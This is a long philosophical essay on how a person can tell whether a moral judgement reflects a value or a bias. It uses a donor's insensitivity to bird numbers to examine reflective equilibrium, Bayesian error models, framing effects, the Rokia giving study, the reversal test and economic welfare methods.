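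Suppose she is convinced again the following night. Her probability should stay at 53%, because she has to ask how likely the second conviction is *given the first*. Whatever convinced her on Monday, whether value or bias, will almost certainly convince her again on Tuesday, so Tuesday's conviction is about equally likely on both explanations. If she mistakenly applied the same 9 to 8 each night, she would reach 56% after the second night and 76% after the tenth, slightly more than she would learn from the film.

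The same goes for convictions that look different but have one source. She may feel sure that $50 is enough for any number of birds, and also that a charity is being manipulative when it quotes large numbers. If a single difficulty with large numbers would produce both feelings, she can't count them as two independent pieces of evidence against her having that difficulty.

### Cases with known answers

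All these percentages are invented, and real ones would be hard to obtain. Doctors can learn that a blood test is positive in 90% of people with a disease and 30% of people without it, because they can try it on patients whose condition they have confirmed by other means. To obtain such percentages for the film, a researcher would need one group of people whose indifference to numbers is known to be a value and another whose indifference is known to be a bias.

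In some neighbouring subjects, researchers can check people's judgements against known answers. Beckstead mentions a study in which people gave ranges for various quantities, each wide enough that they were 98% sure it contained the true figure. The true figure was outside the range about 46% of the time. Researchers can also check whether the way people habitually choose leaves them worse off by the standard of their own aims. Beckstead says moral biases are harder to detect because people have no agreed standard for moral error.

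One approach is to estimate how often a kind of judgement goes wrong by looking at a subject where the answer is clearer. In a study Beckstead cites, people compared two programmes that would each save 4,500 refugees from cholera, and preferred the one in a camp of 11,000 to the one in a camp of 250,000. They may have valued saving a larger share of a community. But people will walk a few blocks to save $50 on a $150 jacket and not to save $50 on a $2,000 cruise. It is hard to see what value that difference could express, since $50 buys the same things either way. Beckstead concludes that a general habit of attending to proportions probably misled people about the refugees as well.

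The donor can likewise borrow evidence from another case. Beckstead reports that people would pay only 20% more to cut their risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000, although the larger cut is worth about three times as much under the usual theory of choice under risk. The donor's more flattering explanation, that she was doing her fair share when asked, doesn't apply to people paying for their own safety. So people seem to neglect quantities even without that reason, which makes it more likely that she has neglected one too. This inference assumes that the same mental habit is at work in both cases, which is plausible but unproven.

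Beckstead would call her biased. He describes people as making "extreme errors" when they offer about the same to spare 90,000 people a kidney stone as to spare 9,000. That description is fair if the offers measure how good people think the two outcomes are, but not if someone agrees that sparing 90,000 is ten times as good and thinks her own contribution shouldn't depend on that difference.

### Reflective equilibrium

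Philosophers have mostly worked without error rates. Their usual method is *reflective equilibrium*, in which a person adjusts her particular judgements and her general principles to each other until they agree. According to *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024), Nelson Goodman first proposed the method to justify rules of inference, and John Rawls later named it and brought it into ethics.

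Rawls begins by selecting *considered* judgements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the person making them should be reasonably well informed, should not be frightened or upset, and should not stand to gain or lose by the answer. Rawls also lets her discard judgements in which she has little confidence. She then looks for principles that account for the remaining judgements. When a principle and a judgement conflict, she may revise either, and she continues until nothing conflicts.

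The donor's judgement about her own $50 fails Rawls's conditions because the money is hers, so she should ask instead what a stranger in her position should give. She judges that he should give $50, whether for 2,000 birds or 200,000. She also judges that each bird matters equally, and that if he can help only one flock, he should help the larger.

She first tries the principle that people should give in proportion to the number helped. This fits her view that each bird matters equally, but it requires $5,000 for the larger flock and only 50 cents for a flock of twenty. She could accept that and give up her judgement about the $50. Instead, she tries the principle that everyone should give a fair share when asked. This explains the flat $50 but not why the stranger should prefer the larger flock, so she adds that the share should be fixed and go where it will do the most good. Either solution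 makes her views consistent, but her indifference to the number counts as a mistake only if she accepts the $5,000.

This is a *narrow* equilibrium, because she has only matched principles to the judgements she began with. Rawls favoured a *wide* one, in which she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from other fields, including psychology. Norman Daniels, who developed the method, adds that these background theories need some support besides the judgements they are supposed to back up. This is another form of the rule against counting one conviction twice. If the donor believes in fixed shares because $50 felt right, she can't then cite fixed shares as further evidence that $50 was right.

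Rawls meant his entry conditions to keep out distorted judgements, so anyone who applies them must already have a view about what distorts judgement. The picture of the oiled bird upset the donor. If distress clouds judgement, she should set aside whatever she thought while looking at it. But if distress is part of how people grasp that an animal is suffering, she would be setting aside her best evidence. The condition that judgements be held with confidence has a similar problem. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* describes a man with far-right commitments who also feels some hesitant attraction to equality. If he discards his hesitant judgements, he loses the only ones that might have corrected the rest. The philosopher David Lewis preferred to include every opinion a person has, which avoids deciding in advance what counts as distortion, but the person must still work out later which opinions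 to trust.

### Whether it only tidies up prejudice

Richard Brandt objected that the method gives no reason to think a person's firmest beliefs are the most credible. If they aren't, bringing them into agreement might produce only a consistent fiction. R. M. Hare and Peter Singer also suspected that considered judgements may be prejudices, and Singer argued that some are emotional reactions left over from human evolution. Training doesn't seem to protect people from bias. In a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, the order and wording of moral puzzles affected professional philosophers' answers, and neither reflection nor expertise in the topic reduced the effect.

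Defenders reply that the objection applies only to the narrow version of the method. T. M. Scanlon points out that a person using the method also learns about her judgements and may change them. Folke Tersman adds that if Singer has shown that a reaction is unreliable, Singer's argument can become one of the background theories, and the person can drop the reaction because of it.

Singer answered that a method able to absorb any criticism is "close to vacuous". Scanlon largely accepts this, but he thinks the method does rule out the idea that some class of judgements is justified in advance or deserves no consideration.

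The defenders of reflective equilibrium seem right that it need not preserve prejudice. But when it removes a prejudice, it relies on a finding about which judgements go wrong and a premise about what counts as going wrong. If the donor already has an error model, the method lets her use it to revise her judgements, but it doesn't supply the model.

### Equilibrium on a computer

For decades nobody had described the back and forth precisely enough to calculate where it would lead. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) does so with a formal model. The simulated person has a set of commitments and a theory, and revises them in turn. According to a project page by the research group DebateLab@KIT, she tries to balance three conflicting aims: *account* (her theory should cover her commitments), *systematicity* (it should be a proper theory, not just a list of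 them), and *faithfulness* (she shouldn't stray too far from her initial commitments).

These aims conflict in the donor's two equilibria. Accepting the proportional principle gives her a very simple theory but requires her to give up one of her initial judgements. The amended fair-share principle lets her keep all of them but has more parts. A simulated donor would choose between the two principles according to how much weight the programmer gave each aim.

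Beisbart and colleagues proved that the process always reaches a fixed point, where adjustment stops. It has to stop because it moves only to better-scoring combinations, and there are finitely many of them. They also found that the adjustment can improve a person's commitments, as advocates of the method had claimed. However, all three aims concern how her commitments and theory fit together or how far she has moved. None of them depends on whether a commitment began as a value or a bias, so a person who started with only biases would also reach a fixed point.

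Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modelled a community. Every simulated person reached an equilibrium, but the community rarely settled on a small number of equilibria, even when they restricted how people could deliberate. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that reflection leads everyone to the same moral truth, but less of a problem for someone trying to learn her own values, since people may really value different things. The donor has more reason to worry that her own reflection could lead to either of two equilibria. Rawls granted that where one person ends up may depend on the course her reflection happened to take.

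### Fitting a curve to moral judgements

Beckstead thinks that philosophers try too hard to make their theories fit their judgements. He compares moral theory to drawing a curve through measurements that contain errors. A wiggly enough curve will pass through every point, but a straight line that misses most of them slightly will usually predict better, because the wiggles follow the errors. He means the comparison literally, with intuitions as the data and moral theories as the curves, and he thinks we should use Bayes's rule to weigh hypotheses about what is right together with hypotheses about how intuitions go wrong.

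The more error a person expects in her judgements, the less she should try to fit every one of them and the more she should rely on her priors, meaning how plausible each theory was before she consulted her intuitions about cases. Beckstead expects a lot of error, because whole societies have been confidently wrong about slavery and the treatment of women, and he sees little reason to think the present generation is the first to escape such mistakes.

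The possibility of bias affects how much a counterexample should lower someone's confidence in a moral theory. Suppose she is 90% confident in the theory and gives the other 10% to a single rival. The theory permits an act that the rival forbids, and the act strikes her as wrong. If intuitions of this kind are right 60% of the time, she had a 40% chance of having this one if the theory is true and a 60% chance if the rival is. Her odds in favour of the theory fall from 9 to 1 to 6 to 1, and her confidence falls from 90% to 86%. Five such intuitions with independent errors would lower it to 54%. But if the five are responses to versions of one story, and a single bias could account for them all, her confidence should stay close to 86%.

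Beckstead has seen philosophers reject utilitarianism mainly because they feel that no number of headaches could be worse than a death. They can invent endless variations on that example, but if people are bad at imagining large numbers, every variation will mislead them in the same way. He takes some counterexamples seriously. Average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their average wellbeing, implies that a hell full of tortured people becomes better when more people arrive who suffer slightly less. He considers this close to fatal, because people are sure that adding miserable lives is bad, and those who liked the theory had been thinking only of happy populations.

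The donor will find it hard to follow the advice to rely on priors, because her priors are judgements too. Beckstead lists background theories, basic hunches and perhaps a preference for simplicity among the sources of priors, and he admits that judgements about general principles are also less reliable than most people believe. Simplicity alone gives her no reason to suspect a bias, because her offers, plotted against the number of birds, lie on a flat line, and no curve is simpler. To prefer the explanation that a bias has flattened a rising line, she has to rely on her beliefs that each bird matters equally and that her giving should reflect this. She can use Beckstead's framework to decide how much weight those beliefs deserve once she knows how reliable they are.

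### Choosing which judgements to trust

Michael Huemer is more optimistic. In *Revisionary Intuitionism* (2008), he argues that even a mostly unreliable set of intuitions can lead to knowledge. He imagines a detective who questions six witnesses to a robbery separately. Two report the same licence number for the getaway car, and the other four each report a different one. The detective can be confident in the number that two witnesses gave, even though most of the witnesses are wrong. If all six had picked six letters or digits at random, the chance that any two would match would be about one in 145 million. Similarly, if a third of someone's intuitions were accurate and the rest were wrong in various directions, the accurate ones would stand out because they agreed with one another.

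This works only if the witnesses' mistakes are independent. If two of them had misread the plate through the same dirty window, their agreement would be little evidence that they were right. Moral biases often cause the same problem. A person who favours her own group will have many intuitions that fit together very well because of that bias.

Huemer recognises that biases have a direction, and he thinks this makes them easier to catch. Self-interest, for example, should produce intuitions that favour oneself, so an intuition that doesn't favour oneself is not open to that particular suspicion. He recommends looking for a large body of intuitions that fit together, and distrusting those that flatter one's own culture, that encourage behaviour likely to have helped one's ancestors reproduce, or that favour oneself. Evidence that a bias produced an intuition gives a person reason not to rely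 on it, but no reason to believe the opposite. (Whether such evidence really discredits a judgement is a large dispute of its own.)

He most trusts what he calls *formal* intuitions, which limit how moral judgements can fit together but don't imply that anything in particular is good or bad. One example is that whatever is better than a second thing must also be better than anything the second thing beats. It is hard to see how culture or self-interest would have produced that intuition. He is warier of other general principles, because people tend to test them only against typical cases. For example, most people accept that if one event caused another, the second wouldn't have happened without the first, until they hear about two assassins who fire at the same man. The first bullet to arrive kills him, but the other would have killed him anyway.

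Huemer's rules give the donor some help. Her feeling that $50 is enough saves her money, so she should distrust it. Her feeling that each bird matters equally would cost her money, so that reason for distrust doesn't apply. One of his formal principles also implies that saving the 2,000 birds and then 198,000 more, with nothing lost, is better than saving the 2,000 alone, though it doesn't follow that she must pay more for it.

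The rules can also mislead. A woman brought up to think her own ambitions selfish may have a faint sense that they ought to count. That sense favours her, so under Huemer's rule she should distrust it, although her bias is against herself. The rules model the errors of a typical person, and hers are different. Huemer also believes in moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks, and he defines a bias as something that leads people away from them. Someone who thinks her values depend on her own attitudes would need a different standard for what counts as a bias before using his method.

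### When every kind of feedback may be wrong

So each method requires the donor to trust her calm judgements, her priors, or a list of common biases. In *Learning Normativity* (2020), Abram Demski asks whether anyone could learn without trusting any one thing completely. He is writing about machines that learn from people, but his main example is a child learning to speak. The adults around the child make mistakes, and nobody can write down all the rules of English. Even so, most children learn to tell correct speech from incorrect, and some eventually speak better than their teachers.

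Demski argues that no kind of feedback deserves perfect trust. If people label examples of good and bad behaviour, some of the labels will be wrong. They will also make mistakes when they give examples of how to reason from labels, or advice about how to choose the examples. A learner should therefore be able to revise its view at every level, including its view of what counts as a correction. Since nobody could learn infinitely many levels one by one, he wants a single learner that applies what it learns at one level to the others.

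Demski also wants the learner to be able to reinterpret old feedback. Suppose the donor has always taken the feeling that $50 is right as evidence of what birds are worth. If she later discovers that the same feeling follows any picture of a single animal, she should reinterpret it as a response to the picture and revisit everything she had concluded from it, rather than just trusting it less. His mathematical sketch of a learner has several of the features he wants, but he concedes that it lacks this one.

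People may be poor at giving feedback on their own methods, since an unfair verdict is easier to spot than an unfair way of reaching verdicts. But they can help without having a complete account of what they want. A follow-up post, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, observes that people can often point out that something is wrong without being able to say what would be right.

Demski remarks that a Bayesian learner with the right prior has no special difficulty learning without a perfectly reliable source. The donor could be mistaken about almost any particular judgement and still correct it later, provided she began with some doubt about it and some idea of what would count against it. If she began certain that her strong feelings are never wrong, she would conclude that any friend or experiment that contradicted them was mistaken.

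## Do inconsistent judgements reveal a bias?

The donor can notice that her judgements conflict without an error model. Suppose a friend tells her on Monday that the covers would save 90% of the birds that land on the ponds, and she offers $50. On Thursday another friend tells her that 10% of the birds would die even with the covers, and she offers $20. Both friends described the same outcome. Whatever she values, the covers can't be worth both $50 and $20 to her, so something other than her values must have affected at least one of the offers.

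A *framing effect* is a change in judgement caused by describing the same options differently. Looking for such effects is an attractive way to find biases because nobody has to tell the donor what she ought to care about, but she has to assume that she knows what is irrelevant. If the wording itself mattered to her, her two offers would answer different questions. She also has to know which of the conflicting judgements to give up, because she would be equally consistent if she offered $20 both times, or $50, or nothing.

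People can disagree about what is irrelevant even in the best-known framing effect. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) asked people to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of those who read this version, 72% chose the certain programme. Others read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Of this group, 78% chose the gamble.

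David Mandel replied in 2014 that most people take "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. If so, the certain programme really is more attractive in the first version. The effect vanished in Mandel's experiments when he specified exact numbers, although Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson still found it with exact wording. Calling these choices inconsistent requires first showing that the two descriptions meant the same thing to the people reading them.

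### When the number makes no difference

The donor's case is different because she offered the same $50 when the number of birds changed. Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, calls a measure of people's values biased if their answers respond to something that should not affect them, or fail to respond to something that should. What should affect them depends on the purpose of the measurement. Two offers of $50 don't contradict each other, so they show a bias only if the number of birds should have affected her offer.

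In the original bird study, Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to prevent the deaths of 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. The average offers were about $80, $78 and $88. The questionnaire also described these deaths as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the bird population. People who paid attention to the percentages would have seen a small loss whichever group they were in, and the three groups could reasonably have offered similar sums.

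*Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* treats it as a mistake to give less because the victims are a smaller share of those in need, since the people a donor can't help are no reason to neglect the ones she can. This argument is persuasive when the victims are people, but less so for someone who cares mainly about the survival of a species, because losing 2,000 birds threatens a species with 4,000 left far more than one with 10 million.

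Some of the experiments that Baron reviews come closer to a contradiction. People offered about as much to keep loggers out of one wilderness area as out of three. Others, who had to assume that one area was already safe, offered just as much to protect a second, and those who assumed that two were safe offered just as much for a third, which suggests that people didn't think one protected area was enough. If each of these offers were $30, the three areas would be worth $90 when considered one at a time and $30 when considered together. Different people answered each question in that study, but Baron and Joshua Greene found the same pattern when the same people answered all of them.

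The order of the questions can matter even more. In one study, people began with a broad public good and narrowed it down in several steps to one small part. They offered about a three-hundredth as much for that part as people who considered it alone.

### Misjudging the birds or buying satisfaction

Kahneman and Jack Knetsch suggested in 1992 that people who answer such questions are buying moral satisfaction. If $50 gives the donor the feeling of having helped, and saving more birds wouldn't strengthen that feeling, she has made no mistake in offering $50 for either number. Economists call this feeling a *warm glow*. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* connects it with a more general feature of emotion, which responds to images and stories but hardly to numbers. On that account, she may also be judging how much good the covers would do by how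 strongly she feels, which would be a mistake.

Baron doubts that the warm glow explains much. When researchers ask people to rate a public good's importance rather than pay for it, the ratings are also insensitive to quantity. A warm glow also can't easily explain why people neglect quantity when they pay for their own safety, as in Beckstead's example. Baron and Greene also told people that the size of the good was fixed and that their offer would only help decide whether to provide it. This should have discouraged people from thinking of their offer as a charitable gift, but it made them no more sensitive to size.

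Another possibility is that people have a limited budget for good causes. If so, they should be more sensitive to quantity when asked how much money they would *accept* to lose something, because a budget doesn't limit what a person can receive. But these answers are not sensitive enough either.

Baron's own explanation is that people judge how important a *type* of thing is and then choose a sum of money to match. Most people say that life is more important than money without asking how much of either is at stake. They feel tricked if someone then asks whether they would spend $100,000 to extend a random patient's life by an hour. In a study from New Zealand, people's ratings of the total value of government services rose with what the services cost, which makes sense. But other people's ratings of the services' value *per dollar* rose with cost just as strongly, as though they were answering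 the same question.

These results make it unlikely that insensitivity to numbers reflects only a desire for moral satisfaction. But they come mostly from surveys, and someone who gives real money to a charity may still be doing it for the satisfaction.

One of Baron's remedies would let the donor test herself by reversing the question. She has said she would give $50 to save 2,000 birds, so her friend could ask how many birds a gift of $500 would have to save. Suppose she answers 20,000. She has now said that saving 20,000 birds is worth $500 and that saving 200,000 is worth $50. Her own answers really do conflict, without anyone having to tell her that numbers matter.

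It still doesn't show which answer is wrong. In one of Baron and Greene's experiments, people said how much they would pay for each death that a safety device prevented, and the sum was the same whether it prevented one death or ten. Taken at face value, those answers make preventing ten deaths worth ten times as much as preventing one. But Baron thinks people were again matching a sum to the importance of preventing deaths, and would have named much the same sum for all ten together. If the donor's friend asks her for a price per bird, she might say two and a half cents, which comes to $5,000 for the larger flock, but that answer may ignore the number of birds just as her flat $50 does. Someone who thinks of her gift as her fair share, and not a price, could also reply that she priced the birds only because she was asked to.

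### Rokia

*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) is the best-known attempt to correct an inconsistency in giving. People tend to give more to a victim they can identify than to victims they know only as statistics, and the paper examines what donors do once they learn of this tendency.

They paid 121 people at an American university $5 each to fill in a survey about technology. Each person then received a letter inviting them to give some of the money to the charity Save the Children. Some letters described Rokia, a desperately poor seven-year-old girl in Mali, and included her picture. Others gave statistics about food shortages affecting millions of people in Africa. Half of the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics. The average gifts were as follows:

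| Letter | Without the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Rokia | $2.83 | $1.36 |
| Statistics | $1.17 | $1.26 |

The lesson reduced the gap in donations between the two letters from $1.66 to 10 cents, almost entirely because people gave less to Rokia. This made their giving more consistent, but it would have been just as consistent if they had raised their gifts to the statistical victims to $2.83, and they had not been told which way to adjust. In a second experiment, Small and colleagues reworded the lesson to describe people as reacting *less* strongly to statistics, and this made no detectable difference.

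The amounts donated fit two accounts. The lesson may have removed a distortion caused by sympathy and left the donors' real values behind, in which case a starving child was worth about $1.30 to them all along. Or the picture of Rokia may have made them feel, for once, how much a starving child matters, and the lesson may have led them to dismiss that feeling. Small and colleagues write that there is no correct amount to give, so the bias is only that people care inconsistently. They don't claim that donors gave too much to Rokia or too little to the others.

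A donor who mainly wants to relieve hunger has a reason to regret the correction. The average gift across both letters fell from $2.00 to $1.31, so the more consistent donors probably did less good.

Small and colleagues think that deliberate thought can weaken sympathy but can't easily create it. In a third experiment, people gave $2.38 when they read only about Rokia and $1.43 when they read about her together with the statistics. In a fourth, people who had just done some arithmetic gave less to Rokia than people who had just described their feelings, but neither task changed what people gave in response to the statistics.

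These experiments were small, and the effect may not be real. Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated parts of the study in 2023 with hypothetical donations. An identified victim made essentially no difference to what people said they would give, and FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in the same database of replications, records the attempt as a failure. Maier and colleagues also reanalysed other researchers' earlier experiments, and the average effect was close to zero after they allowed for the tendency of journals to publish positive results. *The elusive power of the individual victim* compared appeals about one victim with appeals about many and found no difference either. The amounts in the table are therefore weak evidence about donors in general, but the difficulty they illustrate would arise for anyone who did give $2.83 in response to one letter and $1.17 in response to the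 other.

One way to choose between conflicting judgements is to keep the one a person makes when she can see both options. In ten studies with 9,187 participants, *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested* (Erlandsson, 2021) compared people who judged one medical project at a time with people who judged two together or had to choose between them. When people could compare the projects, they favoured saving fewer lives now over more lives in the future, but they did not favour saving fewer identified lives over more statistical ones. So comparison doesn't always make people choose to save the most lives, and it may show which preferences they are willing to stand by.

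But this rule assumes that people judge better when they compare, which isn't always obvious. Small and colleagues describe an experiment in which some people could give to a single child, a group of children or both. These people treated the two about equally, but gave less on average than people who considered only the child or only the group. Comparing the options may have corrected an excess of sympathy, or it may have made each child's need harder to feel.

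### The reversal test

The donor could also check whether her attitudes to changes in opposite directions conflict. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) devised two such checks for *status quo bias*, an unjustified preference for how things already are.

Bostrom and Ord's main example is a safe and affordable way of making people more intelligent. Many people expect that this would have bad consequences overall. The *reversal test* is to ask them whether it would be better to make everyone slightly *less* intelligent. Hardly anyone thinks so. But anyone who thinks that both more and less intelligence would be worse must believe that the present level is about the best. Human intelligence could have settled at many levels, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if it had settled at the best one. They conclude that anyone who opposes both changes should explain why, and that if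 they can't, we should suspect status quo bias. LessWrong's *reversal test* applies the same reasoning to people who object to longer lives but wouldn't welcome shorter ones.

Opponents may well have an explanation. Evolution might have balanced the benefits of intelligence against its drawbacks, though in conditions very unlike today's. Or another level might be better than the present one, but a change in either direction would be expensive or dangerous.

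The *double reversal test* accounts for the drawbacks of change itself. Suppose average intelligence is 100 on some scale, and a chemical that nobody can remove is about to get into the water and lower it to 95. A safe gene therapy would permanently raise it by 5 points, keeping it at 100. Most people would want the therapy. Years later, the chemical is about to disappear, and average intelligence will rise to 105 unless doctors reverse the therapy. Most people would say the doctors should not reverse it.

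If it would be good to let intelligence rise to 105 in that case, 105 can't be so bad in itself. Keeping intelligence at 100 would now require an intervention, so people who opposed a change because of its cost or danger can't easily use the same reason to defend the old level. Bostrom and Ord take this as strong, though not conclusive, evidence that the therapy would have been good even without the chemical.

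The argument has a gap, because people may refuse to reverse the therapy for a reason other than thinking 105 is better than 100. They may think doctors should never deliberately make anyone less intelligent, even if a lower level would be better for society. Their two answers would then reflect a single principle about what doctors may do to people.

### Valuing what already exists

Attachment to what exists may also be a value in its own right. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people have reason to preserve valuable things because those particular things exist, and not just for the amount of value they contain. He had used the same pencil eraser throughout his career and wouldn't have wanted to exchange it for a better one. He also thought something is lost when people destroy a valuable thing to replace it with a slightly more valuable one.

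A parent can fail the reversal test in this way. She would not exchange her daughter for a slightly cleverer child or a slightly less clever one, because she loves her daughter, and a child with better qualities would still be a different child. Nobody would conclude that she must think her daughter's intelligence is exactly ideal, or suspect her of status quo bias if she doesn't.

Jacob Nebel (2015) argues on similar grounds that a preference for the status quo can be fully rational. If rationality requires only that a person's preferences be consistent with each other, it is hard to see why preferring existing things would be irrational. If rationality also requires good reasons, a thing's existing value may be one. Bostrom and Ord accept that people can sometimes justify preferring the status quo. Nebel's argument makes such justifications easier to find, because a person may be able to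 answer the test without claiming that the present level is the best.

Cohen's argument protects particular valuable things, so it applies more easily to a daughter or a college than to an average score. To use it, opponents of raising intelligence would have to name something valuable that the change would destroy, such as a way of life built around people's present abilities. The argument also gives little support to someone who receives a mug and five minutes later demands far more to sell it than he would have paid for it. The mug has hardly had time to become important to him, though he might call his reluctance conservatism. Still, there is no sharp line between his attachment to the mug and Cohen's to the eraser, and the reversal test gives the same result for both.

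### Choices that depend on the frame

Economists have tried to draw conclusions from inconsistent choices without first deciding which choices are mistaken. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009) distinguish the options a person has from the conditions under which she chooses, such as the wording, the order of the options or the time of day. They count one option as better for her than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the conditions.

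The donor was willing to give $50 on Monday and $20 on Thursday. She would pay $15 for the covers under either description and $60 under neither, but whether she would pay $35 depends on the description. Bernheim and Rangel would conclude only that the covers are worth somewhere between $20 and $50 to her. An economist who wants a narrower range must find a reason to disregard one of the choices, such as evidence that the donor misunderstood Thursday's description.

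This approach seems cautious, but it assumes that she doesn't care about the description itself, and that whatever she chooses under *every* description is better for her. It therefore cannot detect a bias that affects all her choices. If she offers $50 regardless of the number of birds or the wording of the question, Bernheim and Rangel's method will treat her indifference to the number as a preference.

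Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck (2020) consider groups of people who each choose only once. Suppose an online shop has a box for adding a small donation to the bill. The box is already ticked for a randomly chosen half of customers, and 80% of them donate. It is empty for the other half, and 30% of them donate. Goldin and Reck assume that a ticked box never makes anyone less likely to donate. Then 30% of customers would donate either way, 20% would refuse either way, and the remaining 50% would leave the box as they found it.

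They then assume that people who would make the same choice either way are choosing what they prefer. Of these consistent customers, 30 out of every 50 donate, or 60%. This does not yet show what the half who go along with the box prefer, so the share of all customers who would prefer to donate could be anywhere from 30% to 80%.

To get a single figure, an economist needs another assumption, about how the inconsistent customers compare with the others. If they have the same preferences, 60% of all customers want to donate. But perhaps most of the inconsistent customers don't want to donate and are just too busy or embarrassed to untick the box. If only one in ten of them wants to donate, the total is 30% + 5% = 35%. A shop that wanted to follow the majority would tick the box in the first case and leave it empty in the second. Goldin and Reck suggest adjusting for differences such as age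 and income, but this works only if the measured differences account for any difference in preferences between the two groups.

Both methods also assume that the person had a preference before anyone described the options to her. Baron reports that many psychologists think people construct their values while answering the question, though he thinks it is too early to give up on measuring values. If those psychologists are right about the donor, neither $20 nor $50 is a distorted version of a figure she already had.

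### When a choice could be improved

Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, ask directly when economists may disregard a choice. They call a choice *improvable* if someone with the same information, full knowledge of what the chooser wants and perfect skill at pursuing it would have chosen differently. They prefer this word to "mistaken" because a shortcut can be sensible for a busy person and still lead to a worse result. Economists have used several signs that a choice is improvable:

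- The person misunderstands her options or what will follow from them.
- She misunderstands a general principle that affects the result, such as compound interest.
- She chooses in conditions that impair her understanding.
- She contradicts herself, for instance by reversing a choice or breaking an axiom of rational choice.
- She picks an option that is plainly worse than another.
- Her choice conflicts with expert opinion or with what nearly everyone thinks is reasonable.

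Two newer signs of bias are that the person has little confidence in her choice, and that people choose the same way in a similar task where doing so is certainly a mistake. Beckstead used the second sign when he argued from choices about jackets and cruises to choices about refugees.

Nothing on the list directly detects a person who understands everything, reasons perfectly and wants the wrong thing. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that any evidence could. Suppose a critic claims that people who drink a lot of sugary drinks care too little about their health. The critic might show that they underestimate the risk of disease, or have never thought about it, but then their mistake is about the consequences. If one of these people knows all the consequences and still thinks the drinks are worth it, no further fact will prove her wrong.

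Even for the mistakes economists hope to detect, the signs can disagree. Bernheim and colleagues asked 999 people to choose between bags of coloured tickets. One bag might pay $14 for certain while the other gave a 50% chance of $30, worth $15 on average. In other choices the certain sum was a dollar more than the gamble's average value. Someone who cared only about the average would have taken the certain sum half the time. People in the main analysis took it 74% of the time when one bag offered it. This caution might be a preference for safety or a mistake.

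Participants filled in a table of the chances and prizes as a test of their understanding. Those who filled it in correctly were, if anything, more cautious, taking the certain sum 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those who made errors. So misunderstanding the chances did not seem to explain the caution. The evidence from confidence suggested that people who were not cautious were making the mistake. For the remaining method, Bernheim and colleagues replaced the gamble with a certain payment that people had to calculate, such as half of $30, so that taking $14 was an error. People made errors resembling their cautious choices, which suggested instead that caution was the mistake.

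Further experiments gave reasons to distrust the two newer methods. People often reported low confidence because they feared bad luck or liked both options about equally, and neither implies a bad choice. Many of the errors in the risk-free task came from people who thought it involved a risk. When people understood that it didn't, their choices in it bore little resemblance to their cautious choices. But the test of understanding missed many choices in the risk-free task that were certainly wrong.

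This should make the donor more careful about using evidence from other cases. People who neglect numbers when buying safety devices may be making the same mistake she makes with birds, or the two may only look alike. To tell, she would have to find out why people neglect numbers in each case.

### Describing the options more finely

The philosopher John Broome pointed out in the early 1990s that any inconsistency will disappear if we describe the options in enough detail. In his example, a man called Maurice prefers visiting Rome to climbing mountains, because mountains frighten him. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers climbing mountains to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences form a circle, which looks clearly inconsistent.

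Maurice can reply that staying at home after turning down Rome, which is restful, is a different option from staying at home after turning down the mountains, which is cowardly. He then has four options instead of three, and his preferences no longer form a circle. The donor can make a similar reply. On Monday she offered $50 for covers that a friend described as saving 90% of the birds, and on Thursday $20 for covers that a friend described as letting 10% die. If those count as different things to buy, she has not contradicted herself.

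Anyone can escape any charge of inconsistency in this way, so requiring people to be consistent rules nothing out without a rule about which differences may matter. Broome's rule is that two outcomes count as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. Under this rule, Maurice's reply succeeds if it is reasonable to care about being a coward, and the donor's fails if it is unreasonable to care whether someone mentions the surviving birds or the dying ones.

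Few people would defend a preference between those two descriptions, so she can safely treat the difference between Monday and Thursday as a mistake. But if she gives $50 when a friend asks and $45 when a stranger does, she is inconsistent only if it is unreasonable to care who is asking, and she can't settle that by comparing the two gifts.

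## Does knowing where a concern came from show whether it is a value?

The donor may learn more by asking what led her to give the extra $5 for her friend. Perhaps her parents praised her whenever she did what a friend asked, and the habit stuck. Or perhaps people evolved to please their allies because those who did got help in return. Either history might make the concern behind the $5 look less like a value. People often dismiss a concern as "only" upbringing or "only" instinct, and sometimes they are right.

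### Correcting an unwanted influence

In 1994 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke used the term *mental contamination* for cases where a person has a judgement, feeling or action she doesn't want because of mental processing she is unaware of or can't control. To correct it, they argued, she must notice the influence, want to be rid of it, know which way and how far it pushed her, and be able to adjust her judgement by that amount.

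Suppose the picture of the oiled bird raised the donor's offer from $35 to $50, and she decides that the picture shouldn't count. If she thinks it added $25, she will cut her offer to $25, which is $10 too low instead of $15 too high. If she thinks the picture lowered her offer, she will raise it and end up even further from $35.

Wilson and Brekke (quoted in Econlib, 2010) report that studies of warnings seem to conflict. In some, people who knew about an influence removed it completely, while in others they corrected too little. People can also correct too much. Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993) showed people favourable or unfavourable words in one task, then asked for their impressions of someone in another. The impressions were normally more favourable after favourable words than after unfavourable ones, but reminding people of the first task reversed this.

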